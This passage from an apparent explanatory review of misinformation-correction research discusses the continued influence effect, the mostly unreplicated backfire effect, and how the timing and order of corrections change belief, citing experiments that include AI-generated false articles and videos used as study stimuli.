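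In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) used this difference to test the two explanations. They gave 435 people in the UK a report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in a river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of errors. Some participants learned about each reporter's record just before reading the statement. Others learned about it only after reading the statement and answering questions about how they understood the situation. Everyone then did unrelated tasks for 45 minutes before rating statements, such as one that the company should take responsibility.

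When participants knew the reporters' records in advance, they relied more on the accusation if the accuser was credible, and less if the reporter retracting it was credible. When they learned the records afterwards, neither reporter's credibility had a detectable effect, and the Bayes factors favoured no effect by 5 or 6 to 1. Participants' understanding of the event just after the retraction also predicted how much they relied on the accusation later, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of that correlation may arise because the two measures used similar questions, but the effect of timing is hard to explain by retrieval alone. Participants' measured understanding didn't fully account for the influence of the retracting reporter's credibility, so a failure to update that understanding is probably not the whole explanation.

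This order effect violates Bayes' rule, because both groups received the same facts about the same reporters. Average reliance on the accusation was about the same whether people learned the reporters' records early or late, so comparing only the two averages would have missed that timing changed whether people used the records. The result may partly reflect forgetting, since the researchers chose the 45-minute delay to let any temporary link between a late description and the earlier statement fade.

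### How much influence usually remains

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was small on average, and far smaller than in the fire experiments. The correlation was −0.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, and only just significant (p = .045).

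The average covers very different situations. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original misinformation. They worked less well when that source was credible, when people had encountered the claim several times, or when time had passed before the correction. The effect of repetition is consistent with the retrieval explanation, and the effect of coherence with the mental-model explanation.

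A correction can greatly reduce a falsehood's influence and still leave a little of it behind. In *Identifying the Cognitive and Affective Dynamics of Correcting Climate Misinformation* (2026), Göbel, Huff and colleagues showed people a short AI-generated video falsely claiming that volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than humans do. In preliminary results from 879 participants, corrections lowered reliance on the claim by 0.83 standard deviations compared with the video alone. Corrections that gave a causal alternative worked better than simple retractions, so the advantage Johnson and Seifert found with written material seems to carry over to video. The researchers also varied how strongly cues in the video guided viewers' attention, which changed the presentation more than the content. These cues appeared to help mainly when the correction included an alternative, but the evidence for that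 difference was weak (p = .093).

How much corrections reduce belief in science-related misinformation is disputed. Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis combined 205 effects from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants, and estimated that corrections reduced belief by 0.19 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a useful one. Corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the issue was not politically polarised.

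Butler and colleagues challenged this analysis in a 2025 article, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) explain that they combined several kinds of research, including studies of debunking, belief perseverance and continued influence. An average over these designs is hard to interpret because some measure how much of a claim's influence a correction removes and others measure how much remains.

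Researchers also disagree about who is most affected. *The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026) found no significant effect of age among 259 people aged 21 to 79 tested online, after adjusting for how well they had taken in the material. Among 143 people aged 56 to 92 tested in person, retractions became less effective in advanced old age. Age could still matter in practice despite the online result, because the analysis deliberately set aside differences in how much people took in. If some older readers take in less of a report, they may also take in less of its correction.

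### Conclusions that outlast the claim

Most people don't defend the retracted claim when asked about it directly. In the 1993 experiment with the shop across the street, 64.5% of all the students referred to the paint and gas at some point as if nobody had contradicted the reports, but only 13.1% named them when asked what was responsible for the fire. The influence a falsehood retains therefore depends on whether researchers ask about the claim itself or about what follows from it.

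van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, made this difference the subject of two experiments. In the first, 263 Americans read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The researchers measured belief in the fraud and also what participants concluded about the person's character and likely behaviour. The second experiment, with 429 Dutch adults, used several formats of correction and added questions about how participants evaluated the person. In both, corrections reversed belief in the fraud more easily than the conclusions people had drawn from it, and the format didn't change this pattern.

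Suppose a reader reads that an accountant has stolen from a charity, and concludes that the accountant is greedy. A correction then shows that no money is missing. The reader accepts this, but the correction doesn't address greed, so the reader will still think the accountant is greedy unless they remember that the theft was their only reason for thinking so. A fact-checker could try to prevent this by correcting the conclusion as well as the claim.

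Voters may judge politicians in the same way. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, showed Americans mock social media posts about many fictional candidates. For some candidates, one post made an accusation of misconduct and a second refuted it, while for others both posts were neutral. In two experiments, which analyzed data from 437 and 517 people, participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those never accused (d = 0.56 and 0.50). The effect was about half that size 20 to 30 minutes later, and no smaller after two days. Participants also chose the cleared candidates less often in imaginary elections. Because each person rated both kinds of candidate, these effect sizes reflect how consistent the gap was from person to person, so they are not directly comparable with those from the fire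 experiments.

The effect on ratings persisted when the researchers looked only at candidates whose posts, including the refutation, a participant had remembered correctly. This is more evidence that the effect isn't simply a failure to recall the refutation, although the analysis had to leave out many participants. The effect on immediate ratings was larger among younger people, those who trusted their intuitions more and those who knew less about digital media. Political orientation made no difference, but the posts contained few partisan cues.

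A false accusation sometimes stops influencing people once it is retracted. Cohen and colleagues mention two earlier sets of studies in which retractions fully removed the effect of an accusation against an ordinary person, or even overcorrected for it. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three further experiments, in which participants read 27 statements about a man named John. Most were neutral, but one described misconduct, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and another made it more plausible by mentioning a visit to a marriage therapist. Even with this supporting detail, the experiments found mixed evidence that the accusation still affected people's impressions after it was retracted.

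A correction can therefore change people's belief in a claim more than it changes the conclusions they drew from it. Two people might both rate their belief in an accusation at 10 out of 100 after a correction and still disagree about whether to vote for the person accused. The AI dialogue experiments usually focus on belief in the claim itself, which corrections seem to reverse most easily.

### Correcting a misleading article written by AI

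*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether warning people about a source could replace a correction. The misinformation was an article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote it, with some editing by the researchers. A control group read an article without the misleading arguments. Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory from 0 to 10.

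In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, the article raised agreement whether its byline named ChatGPT or a human author. Some participants first read a warning that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent facts. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced participants who weren't warned. Adding a disclaimer after the article that ChatGPT can make mistakes also made no detectable difference.

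For the second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers used a new article containing fabricated experts and statistics. They added a 77-word correction that said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that listed criticisms of the theory. The correction alone reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations. This was less than half of the 0.82 that Spearing and colleagues cite from an earlier meta-analysis of corrections, perhaps because the correction didn't address each false argument. The warning alone again had no significant effect (0.25 standard deviations), but the data did not show that the correction worked better than the warning.

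Participants who read the warning before the article and the correction after it agreed less than those who read only one of them. They were the only group whose answers did not differ significantly from the control group's. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the misinformation's influence. The data don't support a claim that strong, because the Bayes factor in favour of no difference was only 2.11. With about 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest remaining influence.

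The researchers suggest that the warning failed on its own because it made people suspicious without telling them what was wrong with the arguments. This fits the mental-model explanation, since readers had nothing to replace the arguments with. But the correction also gave new reasons to doubt the theory, such as that it mostly benefits the wealthy and creates few jobs. These reasons could lower agreement with the seven statements even if the fabricated evidence kept its full influence. Answers that match the control group's could mean that people had discarded the article or that two opposing messages had cancelled out.

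## Do corrections ever make false beliefs stronger?

Large experiments have mostly failed to find a backfire effect, in which hearing a correction leaves people further from the truth. The idea became well known after a 2010 paper about the Iraq war, and people have often used it since as a reason not to correct misinformation.

### The Iraq weapons experiment

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, tested corrections inside a news story, where people often meet them. In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock report of a speech by President George W. Bush. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For a randomly chosen group, the story then described a CIA report concluding that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons at the time of the invasion and no programme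 to make them.

Everyone then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement that Iraq had a weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons before US forces arrived.

On average, the correction did not reduce this belief. Among the 97 students who weren't conservatives, 22% agreed with the statement without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. That is a large difference, but each group had so few conservatives that it amounts to about four students.

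A second backfire appeared in spring 2006, in further experiments with 197 students. Bush had said that his tax cuts helped to increase government revenue. With a correction showing that revenue had fallen sharply after the cuts, conservatives' agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67%. A third correction, which didn't backfire, concerned a claim more attractive to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. It reduced belief among moderates and conservatives and had no significant effect on liberals.

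Nyhan and Reifler proposed that people argue in their heads against information they dislike, and may call up so many reasons for their existing view that they come to hold it more strongly. They doubted that distrust of the media could explain the result, since people who distrust a report should ignore it, not move the other way. But they didn't measure what students were thinking as they read, so the counter-arguing was an interpretation.

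The weapons result also didn't replicate when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006 with a shorter article and a simpler question. This time, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. They suggest that conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, or that the Bush administration had stopped relying on weapons to justify it. They also mention the change in wording, which later turned out to matter.

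### A simpler question and no backfire

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire on a much larger scale. They tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and no correction triggered it. They had expected to find it on both the left and the right. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had chosen the most controversial politicians and statements they could find and had run experiments at the height of the presidential primaries.

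At the time of that interview, the study covered 36 issues and 8,100 people, and one issue, the claim about weapons in Iraq, did show backfire. Poynter's introduction says that phrasing the correction more simply removed the effect. Wood, however, says that the team reproduced the backfire with "a convoluted survey item" but could not reproduce it with a simpler one. On this account, the effect disappeared because of a change to the question people answered after the correction.

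The wording of Nyhan and Reifler's original statement suggests how this could happen. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that Iraq had the weapons, made up of a 40% chance that they were still there for US troops to find and a 20% chance that Saddam hid or destroyed them in time. The student then reads about the CIA report and learns from it only that inspectors found nothing. This rules out the possibility that the weapons were still there to find. The chance that Saddam hid or destroyed them rescales from 20% to 33%, and the chance that there were none rescales from 40% to 67%. The student's belief that Iraq had weapons has fallen from 60% to 33%, but agreement with the long statement, which includes the claim that Saddam hid or destroyed them, has risen from 20% to 33%.

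So the same correction can appear to backfire when a person answers one question and to work when they answer the other, even if they make no error of reasoning. The measured endpoint can therefore depend on how researchers word the question as well as on how the correction was worded. This isn't framing in the strict sense, because the two questions are about different claims. The explanation doesn't cover the tax-cut result, because that question was short and plain.

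Other attempts to find backfire on political topics have also failed. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) found none in three large survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, even under conditions that theory suggested should favour it. *Processing political misinformation* reported two experiments that corrected false claims by Donald Trump, and belief in those claims stayed below its starting level after the correction. Nyhan and Reifler themselves, working with Wood and Porter, found that correcting a Trump statement about crime reduced false beliefs whichever candidate people supported.

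### Does repeating a myth make it more believable?

Nyhan and Reifler's result is an example of a *worldview backfire effect*, in which people react against a correction because it threatens something they want to believe. Psychologists have also proposed a *familiarity backfire effect*, which requires no such motive. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have heard it before, a well-established finding known as the illusory truth effect. Corrections usually have to repeat the myth, so readers who later find it familiar but have forgotten that it was false could end up believing it more. This should be most likely after a delay, and with claims that people first hear from the correction.

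The most cited evidence is an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz of a flu vaccine flyer that set out myths beside facts. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts 30 minutes later, and they viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who hadn't seen the flyer. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review of ways to build support for childhood vaccination, cites the study to argue that simply refuting myths can backfire. But when Cameron and colleagues tested the flyer alongside other materials and questioned people a week later, all the materials reduced misconceptions. Those that set myths against facts did best, and those that didn't mention the myths did worst.

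Pluviano and colleagues (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, published evidence that corrections can backfire. Each of their 120 participants saw either myths and facts about vaccines, a chart of risks, photographs of sick children, or unrelated health advice. A week later, those who had read the myths and facts believed more strongly that vaccines cause side effects and autism than did those who had seen the unrelated advice.

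Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated this experiment with 380 people in the UK. They added a group that saw only the myths, each labelled as a myth, because a bare label gives people little to remember except the myth. They also asked seven questions about each outcome, whereas Pluviano and colleagues had asked one. No group ended with stronger misconceptions than the control group, either immediately or a week later, even among the third of participants with the strongest concerns about vaccines.

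Reading the myths and facts together immediately reduced false beliefs. A week later, the advantage over the control group was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The myths alone made no significant difference, and nothing changed people's willingness to vaccinate. Ecker and colleagues acknowledge that the study could have missed small effects. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, they suspect that the earlier result was a false positive from a small sample or reflected unusual scepticism about vaccines among the Italian participants.

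Some researchers still defend the familiarity effect, including Schwarz and Jalbert (2020) and Autry and Duarte (2021). Good evidence shows that repetition makes claims more believable, and corrections repeat the claims they deny. Researchers disagree about whether the added familiarity can outweigh being told that the claim is false. Autry and Duarte argued that earlier studies had corrected claims that readers already knew or could easily guess. In their first experiment, people read a long story in which, for example, a car was "not blue", although nobody had suggested that it was. These readers relied on the false detail more than people who read nothing about the colour. In a second experiment with more varied stories, the difference was not significant.

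Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, suspected that these denials had backfired because they were odd. A reader told for no apparent reason that a car was not blue may wonder why the writer mentioned it. The researchers wrote more natural news reports, including one in which a football club's chairman explains that a player's absence is not due to a failed drug test. Across two experiments with 276 and 604 people, such denials never significantly increased reliance on the claim. In the second experiment, they reduced reliance as measured by rating scales immediately after reading. After a week they had no effect, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 12 to 1.

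Backfire did appear in a third experiment, in which some reports gave people a reason to doubt the denial. In one report, a city spokesperson denied that the cost of a stadium had caused a budget deficit. One participant reasoned that the city denied it, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". When people answered in their own words, the doubtful denials increased reliance on the claim. On rating scales they didn't, and the data favoured no difference by about 9 to 1. Written answers may exaggerate the effect, because people who have never heard of a cause almost never mention it, so any mention can only raise the score.

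That participant's reasoning can be sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the stadium is the cause. They think a spokesperson would issue a denial 60% of the time if the stadium was to blame, but only 20% of the time if it wasn't, because then nobody would have asked. The denial is three times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the reader's probability to about 0.43. Nyhan and Reifler therefore dismissed distrust too quickly. Distrust alone gives people no reason to believe a claim more after it is denied, but they do have a reason if they suspect that the source mainly denies things that are true.

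### Apparent backfire from unreliable questions

Regression to the mean can also make a correction look harmful when people's answers are unstable. Suppose 100 people all hold a belief at 5 on a 0 to 10 scale, but the question is so vague that each answer is randomly two points too high or too low. Half answer 3 and half answer 7. A correction then lowers everyone's real belief to 4, so their second answers are 2 or 6, again at random.

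| Number of people | First answer | Second answer | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 25 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| 25 | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| 25 | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The correction worked equally well on everyone, yet it seems to have backfired for a quarter of them. The 50 people who first answered 3 now average 4, so a researcher who looked only at people with low initial ratings would conclude that the correction had strengthened their belief. In an uncorrected control group, people who first answered 3 would rise further, to an average of 5.

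Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, looked for this pattern in two experiments with 388 and 532 Americans. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims, on topics ranging from the gender pay gap to whether the British spread Marmite contains meat. Only one group received corrections, and both groups rated the claims again three weeks later. The researchers counted an increase of two points or more on a scale of 0 to 10 as a rise in belief. In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of corrected participants showed such a rise on any given claim, compared with 24.0% of uncorrected participants. No claim in either experiment had a significantly higher rate among corrected participants.

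Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured how reliable each question was by correlating the control group's two sets of answers. Belief rose after a correction more often on less reliable questions, with correlations of −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. The importance people attached to a claim didn't predict how often belief rose. Claims that people believed strongly at the outset were no more likely to show a rise, contrary to the usual account of worldview backfire. Claims that were new to people showed more apparent backfire, but people's answers were also least stable on these claims. With only 21 claims, the analysis can't fully separate the effect of novelty from that of unstable answers.

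Reliability can be low even when the question is sound, because some people have no settled belief to report. Someone who has never thought about Marmite, for example, may give a different answer each time.

Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, because they asked each student about a claim only once and compared randomly assigned groups. But an unreliable question still adds random variation to the averages of small groups. A researcher who looks separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives has several chances to find a random difference that looks like a backfire effect. In an earlier review of 72 measures from 31 studies, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer found that single questions made up half of the measures but accounted for 81% of the reported backfire effects.

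Most of this evidence comes from ordinary online samples. Swire-Thompson and colleagues, for example, didn't seek out extreme conspiracy believers, though they note that most studies reporting backfire didn't either. The AI dialogue experiments come closer to testing such people because they recruit participants who already believe a conspiracy theory.

### Learning from a correction without agreeing

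Based on the evidence, we can be fairly confident that a correction usually moves average belief towards the truth and seldom away from it. But people's beliefs can end up further apart even when they all move towards the truth. Suppose one person's belief in a false claim is 80 out of 100 and another's is 40, and the same correction lowers the first by 10 points and the second by 20. The correction hasn't backfired for either person, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 50.

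Such differences do occur. Wood told Poynter that people were "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicted the other political side, and called this a very reliable finding. Even when everyone moves by the same amount, they remain as far apart as before. Wood and Porter also found no difference in policy preferences between people who received corrections and those who didn't, so people who accept the same fact may still draw different conclusions from it.

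Experiments on backfire provide even less evidence about routes. They usually compare people who received a correction with people who did not, so they could not detect a gap like the one between Maria and Daniel.

### Why false beliefs last

Many people still believe things that journalists and officials refuted long ago. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, writes that backfire is extremely rare in practice and that journalists and other researchers exaggerated the 2010 findings. He gives more ordinary reasons why false beliefs persist.

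Corrections often don't reach the people who need them. Among Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check. Asking a chatbot about a post may help, since the correction then reaches someone who has just seen the claim.

Another reason is that the effects of corrections fade while politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the false claim. In April 2011, President Barack Obama released a detailed birth certificate to disprove the rumour that he was born abroad. Belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. Most experiments end at the correction or shortly after it, but people outside the laboratory may hear the false claim many more times.

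Nyhan therefore recommends putting pressure on the politicians who spread false claims as well as informing the public. In one field experiment, researchers reminded American state legislators that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely to make statements that fact-checkers or others publicly questioned. When Trump finally disavowed the rumour about Obama's birthplace in 2016, belief in it seemed to fall.

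## How does the order of falsehood and correction change what people believe?

A correction usually works better after a falsehood than before it. In most experiments the difference is a few points on a 0 to 100 scale, but a very brief correction may work only if it comes after the falsehood. This may seem surprising, because a well-known finding in psychology is that first impressions carry extra weight.

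### First impressions and last words

In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch used six adjectives to describe an imaginary person to students. Some heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and others heard the same words in reverse. Those who heard "intelligent" first formed a better impression. Asch thought the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. A critical person sounds perceptive if we already think of them as intelligent, and spiteful if we already think of them as envious. If corrections worked like this, a falsehood would have an advantage if people heard it before the correction.

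Many later experiments found recency instead. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain when each effect occurs. In the version for judging whether a claim is true, a person's belief S lies between 0 and 1 and changes after every message:

message against the claim: new S = S − αS × n

message for the claim: new S = S + β(1 − S) × p

Here n and p are the strengths of the two messages, from 0 to 1, and α and β measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence. A message against the claim removes a share of the person's current belief, so it has more effect when belief is high. A message in favour removes a share of the remaining doubt, so it has more effect when belief is low.

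Suppose α and β are both 1, a person's belief starts at 0.5 and both messages have a strength of 0.6. If the favourable message comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the unfavourable message comes first, belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. In both cases, the person ends up leaning towards the later message. A person who followed Bayes' rule and found the messages equally strong would end at 0.5 in either order.

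The difference in final belief between the two orders is αβ × n × p, whatever the starting belief. It is 0.36 in this example, but would be 0.04 if both messages had a strength of 0.2. The model therefore predicts large order effects only when both messages are persuasive. It predicts no order effect when both messages support the same side, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

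These formulas apply when people revise their belief after every message. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people who answer only once, at the end of a short and simple series, start from the first item and adjust once for everything else, which tends to produce primacy. When the material is complex, people struggle to hold it all in mind until the end, so they update as they go and recency returns. In a long series, people may pay less attention to each new item, which favours primacy again.

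### Who should speak last in a trial?

Criminal trials are a natural place to test these predictions, since the law decides who speaks last. In Germany the defendant does, while in American federal courts the prosecution may answer the defence's closing argument. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reviews earlier experiments with mock jurors and finds evidence of both primacy and recency.

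In their own experiments, participants read about an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. Few people knew the access code and an eyewitness had identified him, but someone else saw him soon afterwards somewhere hard to reach so quickly. In the first study, with 221 people, participants put the probability of guilt about 12 percentage points lower when the evidence in his favour came last than when evidence for and against him alternated. They also gave fewer guilty verdicts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

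The second study, with 332 people, included the opposite order. Among participants who gave no opinion until the end, the average estimate was 54% when the evidence in the man's favour came last and 69% when the evidence against him did. The researchers asked the others for a provisional verdict halfway through, expecting that this might make early impressions stick. At that point, about 60% of those who had read only the evidence against him leaned towards conviction, compared with 12% of those who had read only the evidence for him. By the end the pattern had reversed, with about 33% of the first group convicting him, compared with 58% of the second.

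Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts this result, since the case was complex. A newer study, Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), supports the model only in part. In it, 159 people received four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence in a fictional criminal case. Participants who rated the probability of guilt after every piece ended at 67% if the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% if it came first. Participants who gave a rating only after each set of four showed no significant order effect, although the model predicts recency for them too.

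Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who read a whole set of evidence at once build a single story, in which the pieces matter more than their order. But the reported statistics imply a gap of roughly 5 points for these participants, with a margin of error of about 10, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the one in the German experiments. In a second study, 93 people judged one side's evidence piece by piece and then the other side's all at once. Their final ratings were 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, again not a significant difference.

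The piece-by-piece participants also estimated how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if innocent. Their ratings at each stage were close to what Bayes' rule predicts from these estimates. This result and the 19-point order effect can both hold, because the rule guarantees the same endpoint only if each item has the same strength in both orders. People may have found an item more or less convincing depending on what they had just read, or small errors may have built up over the eight ratings.

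A correction differs from trial evidence because it is about the falsehood, and may be hard to take in or remember without it. A defence witness, by contrast, can give an alibi without mentioning the prosecution's case.

### Tags before, during and after a headline

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested whether the timing of a correction affects what people believe. In two nearly identical experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 36 social media headlines, half of them true and half fabricated, from 1 to 4. A one-word tag, "true" or "false", appeared immediately before the headline, alongside it, or immediately after the participant had read and rated it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

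The table compares each group's ratings after a week with the control group's.

| When the tag appeared | Change in headlines misclassified | Change in belief in false headlines (1 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer | −0.12 |
| During | 8.6% fewer | −0.08 |
| Before | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other | +0.04 (not significant) |

The percentages are relative, so if the control group misclassified 30 headlines in every 100, a 25.3% reduction would leave about 22. They also combine two kinds of mistake, believing false headlines and doubting true ones. Much of the advantage of showing tags afterwards came from true headlines. On false headlines alone, tags shown after and tags shown during reading did not differ significantly. For correcting false headlines, the results are therefore good evidence against putting the tag first, but weaker evidence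 for waiting until the reader has finished.

The effects on false headlines were modest. On a 0 to 100 scale, a "false" tag shown after the headline lowered belief by about 4 points. Moving the tag from before the headline to after it lowered belief by about 5.5 points, which is more than the whole benefit of the correction. A tag shown before the headline had no detectable benefit a week later.

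Brashier and colleagues explain the result as an effect of feedback. When people read a headline before seeing the tag, they guess whether it is true, and the tag then marks the guess right or wrong. Earlier research on learning found that people remember feedback well, especially when it surprises them. If the tag comes first, they have made no guess, so the tag doesn't surprise them. They may also skim a headline they already know is false, and so never connect the tag with its content.

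The researchers think falsehoods survive correction mainly because people store both the headline and the tag in memory, and the memory of the tag fades sooner. If the main reason were that people refuse to revise existing beliefs, tags shown before the headlines should have worked best, because readers would have had nothing to revise.

Order seems to matter differently for information about a source. In Schaper and Bayen's waterworks experiment, learning about a reporter's record helped people judge an accusation only if they learned it *before* reading what the reporter said. This may be because a record of errors doesn't settle whether a particular statement is true, so readers have to use it while they are weighing the statement, whereas a "false" tag gives them a verdict they can attach to something they have already read.

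The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage feedback would have on a real social network. Participants had to judge every headline, while people scrolling through posts often form no clear opinion that a tag could contradict. But half of the experiment's headlines were false, a much higher share than on social media, where a "false" tag might therefore be more surprising and easier to remember.

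### Correcting a claim before people hear it

A one-word tag gives people no reason to reject a claim. A fuller correction might work better than a tag when it comes before the claim, since readers could use its reasons when they met the claim. *Timing Matters* (Lorko, Čavojová and colleagues, 2026) tested this in one laboratory experiment and three online experiments, with 3,066 people in total. The topics were the war in Ukraine, politics, climate and health.

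For Slovakia's Institute for Financial Policy, Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues (2026) describe two of these experiments in more detail. The experiment on the war had a representative sample of 655 Slovaks. One group rated claims from disinformation websites and then read factual refutations of them. A second group read the refutations first and rated the claims straight afterwards. A third group only read the refutations at first, and the control group only rated the claims. Everyone rated the claims two weeks later.

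Trust in the claims was 6.1 percentage points lower than in the control group when the refutation had come after the first rating, and 4.5 points lower when it had come just before the rating. The refutation had no effect on people who read it and then had no contact with the claims for two weeks.

The other experiment, with 1,266 people, produced a similar but weaker pattern. Once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, corrections had a significant effect only on health claims, lowering trust by 8.3 points when they came after the claims and 5.9 when they came just before. Participants initially trusted health claims most, so corrections had more trust to reduce.

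These results partly conflict with those for headlines. In Slovakia, correcting a claim just beforehand worked almost as well as correcting it afterwards, and the 1.6-point gap in the war experiment could easily be due to chance, with roughly 160 people in each group. In the headline experiments, a tag shown just before the headline had no effect. The content of the corrections probably explains the difference. A refutation has to describe the claim it refutes, so readers know the claim and what is wrong with it before they rate it, whereas a "false" tag on an otherwise empty screen refers to something they haven't read yet.

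The group with the two-week gap is the best test of prebunking as it would often happen in practice, when a health agency corrects a rumour before most people hear it. That group did badly despite detailed refutations. All the groups' refutations were equally old by the final rating, so age alone can't explain the failure. The rating task seems to have helped the other groups connect the refutation with the claim.

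Correcting claims afterwards also made people more sceptical of true statements on the same topics, which prebunking did not. The Prague University of Economics and Business, where two of the researchers work, says in *What Really Works Against Disinformation* that people lost trust in true statements "to some extent", but that the four experiments did not confirm fears of backfire. Brashier and colleagues did not find this added scepticism, probably because they also tagged the true headlines as true.

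#### Why the falsehood may need to come first

*The Effects of Message Order and Debiasing Information in Misinformation Correction* (Dai, Yu and Shen, 2021) offers another explanation, based on how people understand denials. A reader can turn "the door isn't open" into "the door is closed", but most falsehoods have no such ready opposite. To understand "the passenger did not cause the crash", a reader has to think of the passenger causing the crash and mark that idea as false. When the falsehood comes first, the correction brings it back to mind and the reader connects the two. When the correction comes first, the reader can understand the falsehood without thinking of the correction.

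To test this, the researchers wrote a story about a van crash with two possible causes, a distracting passenger and a driver who failed to signal properly. A pilot study had found the two about equally believable and memorable. One cause appeared early and the other near the end, and the researchers varied which one the story described as the mistake. The 271 participants then answered questions about the real cause, the earlier mistaken finding and who was responsible.

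People recalled the facts better when the correction came after the falsehood (an average score of 2.29 out of 3) than when it came before (1.77). The gap was just as large a week later. Participants who recalled the facts better also blamed the right person more. Adding a sentence that explained how the mistake happened also improved recall, although Desai and Reimers found no evidence that such explanations reduce reliance on a falsehood.

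This experiment measured memory and blame, not belief in a claim, and its correction-first story may have been hard to follow. The story gave the true cause first and only later mentioned what an earlier investigation had wrongly concluded. About a third of the people who read this version (48) later remembered the false cause as having come first. Some of the difference in recall may therefore be due to the story being told out of sequence, a problem readers would not face with a separate post and fact-check.

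Other comparisons also tend to favour correcting afterwards, but many change more than the order. In *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (2024), an experiment with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland, debunks were slightly more effective than prebunks. But the prebunks warned about common misleading strategies, so the two groups received different information. Dai and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 65 studies in which refuting misinformation worked better than warning people in advance, and they acknowledge that warnings and refutations can differ in more than timing. Priesol and colleagues mention studies with the opposite result, including one in which prebunking worked better against vaccine conspiracy theories. Correcting in advance may therefore work better for some claims, but nobody has established which ones.

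### Order inside a correction

A chatbot usually can't choose whether it reaches somebody before or after a falsehood. It can choose whether to begin its answer with the myth or the fact. The arguments for each mirror the debate about primacy and recency. Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared the two layouts in four experiments:

| Corrections | People | Delay before the test | Myth-first compared with fact-first |
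|---|---|---|---|
| Climate articles of about 560 words | 588 | None | No difference in general beliefs, but worse on one question |
| Video lectures in an online climate course | 1,002 | About one to four weeks | No difference |
| Texts of about 65 words on five topics | 99 | None | No significant difference |
| The same short texts | 197 | One or three weeks | Myth-first better |

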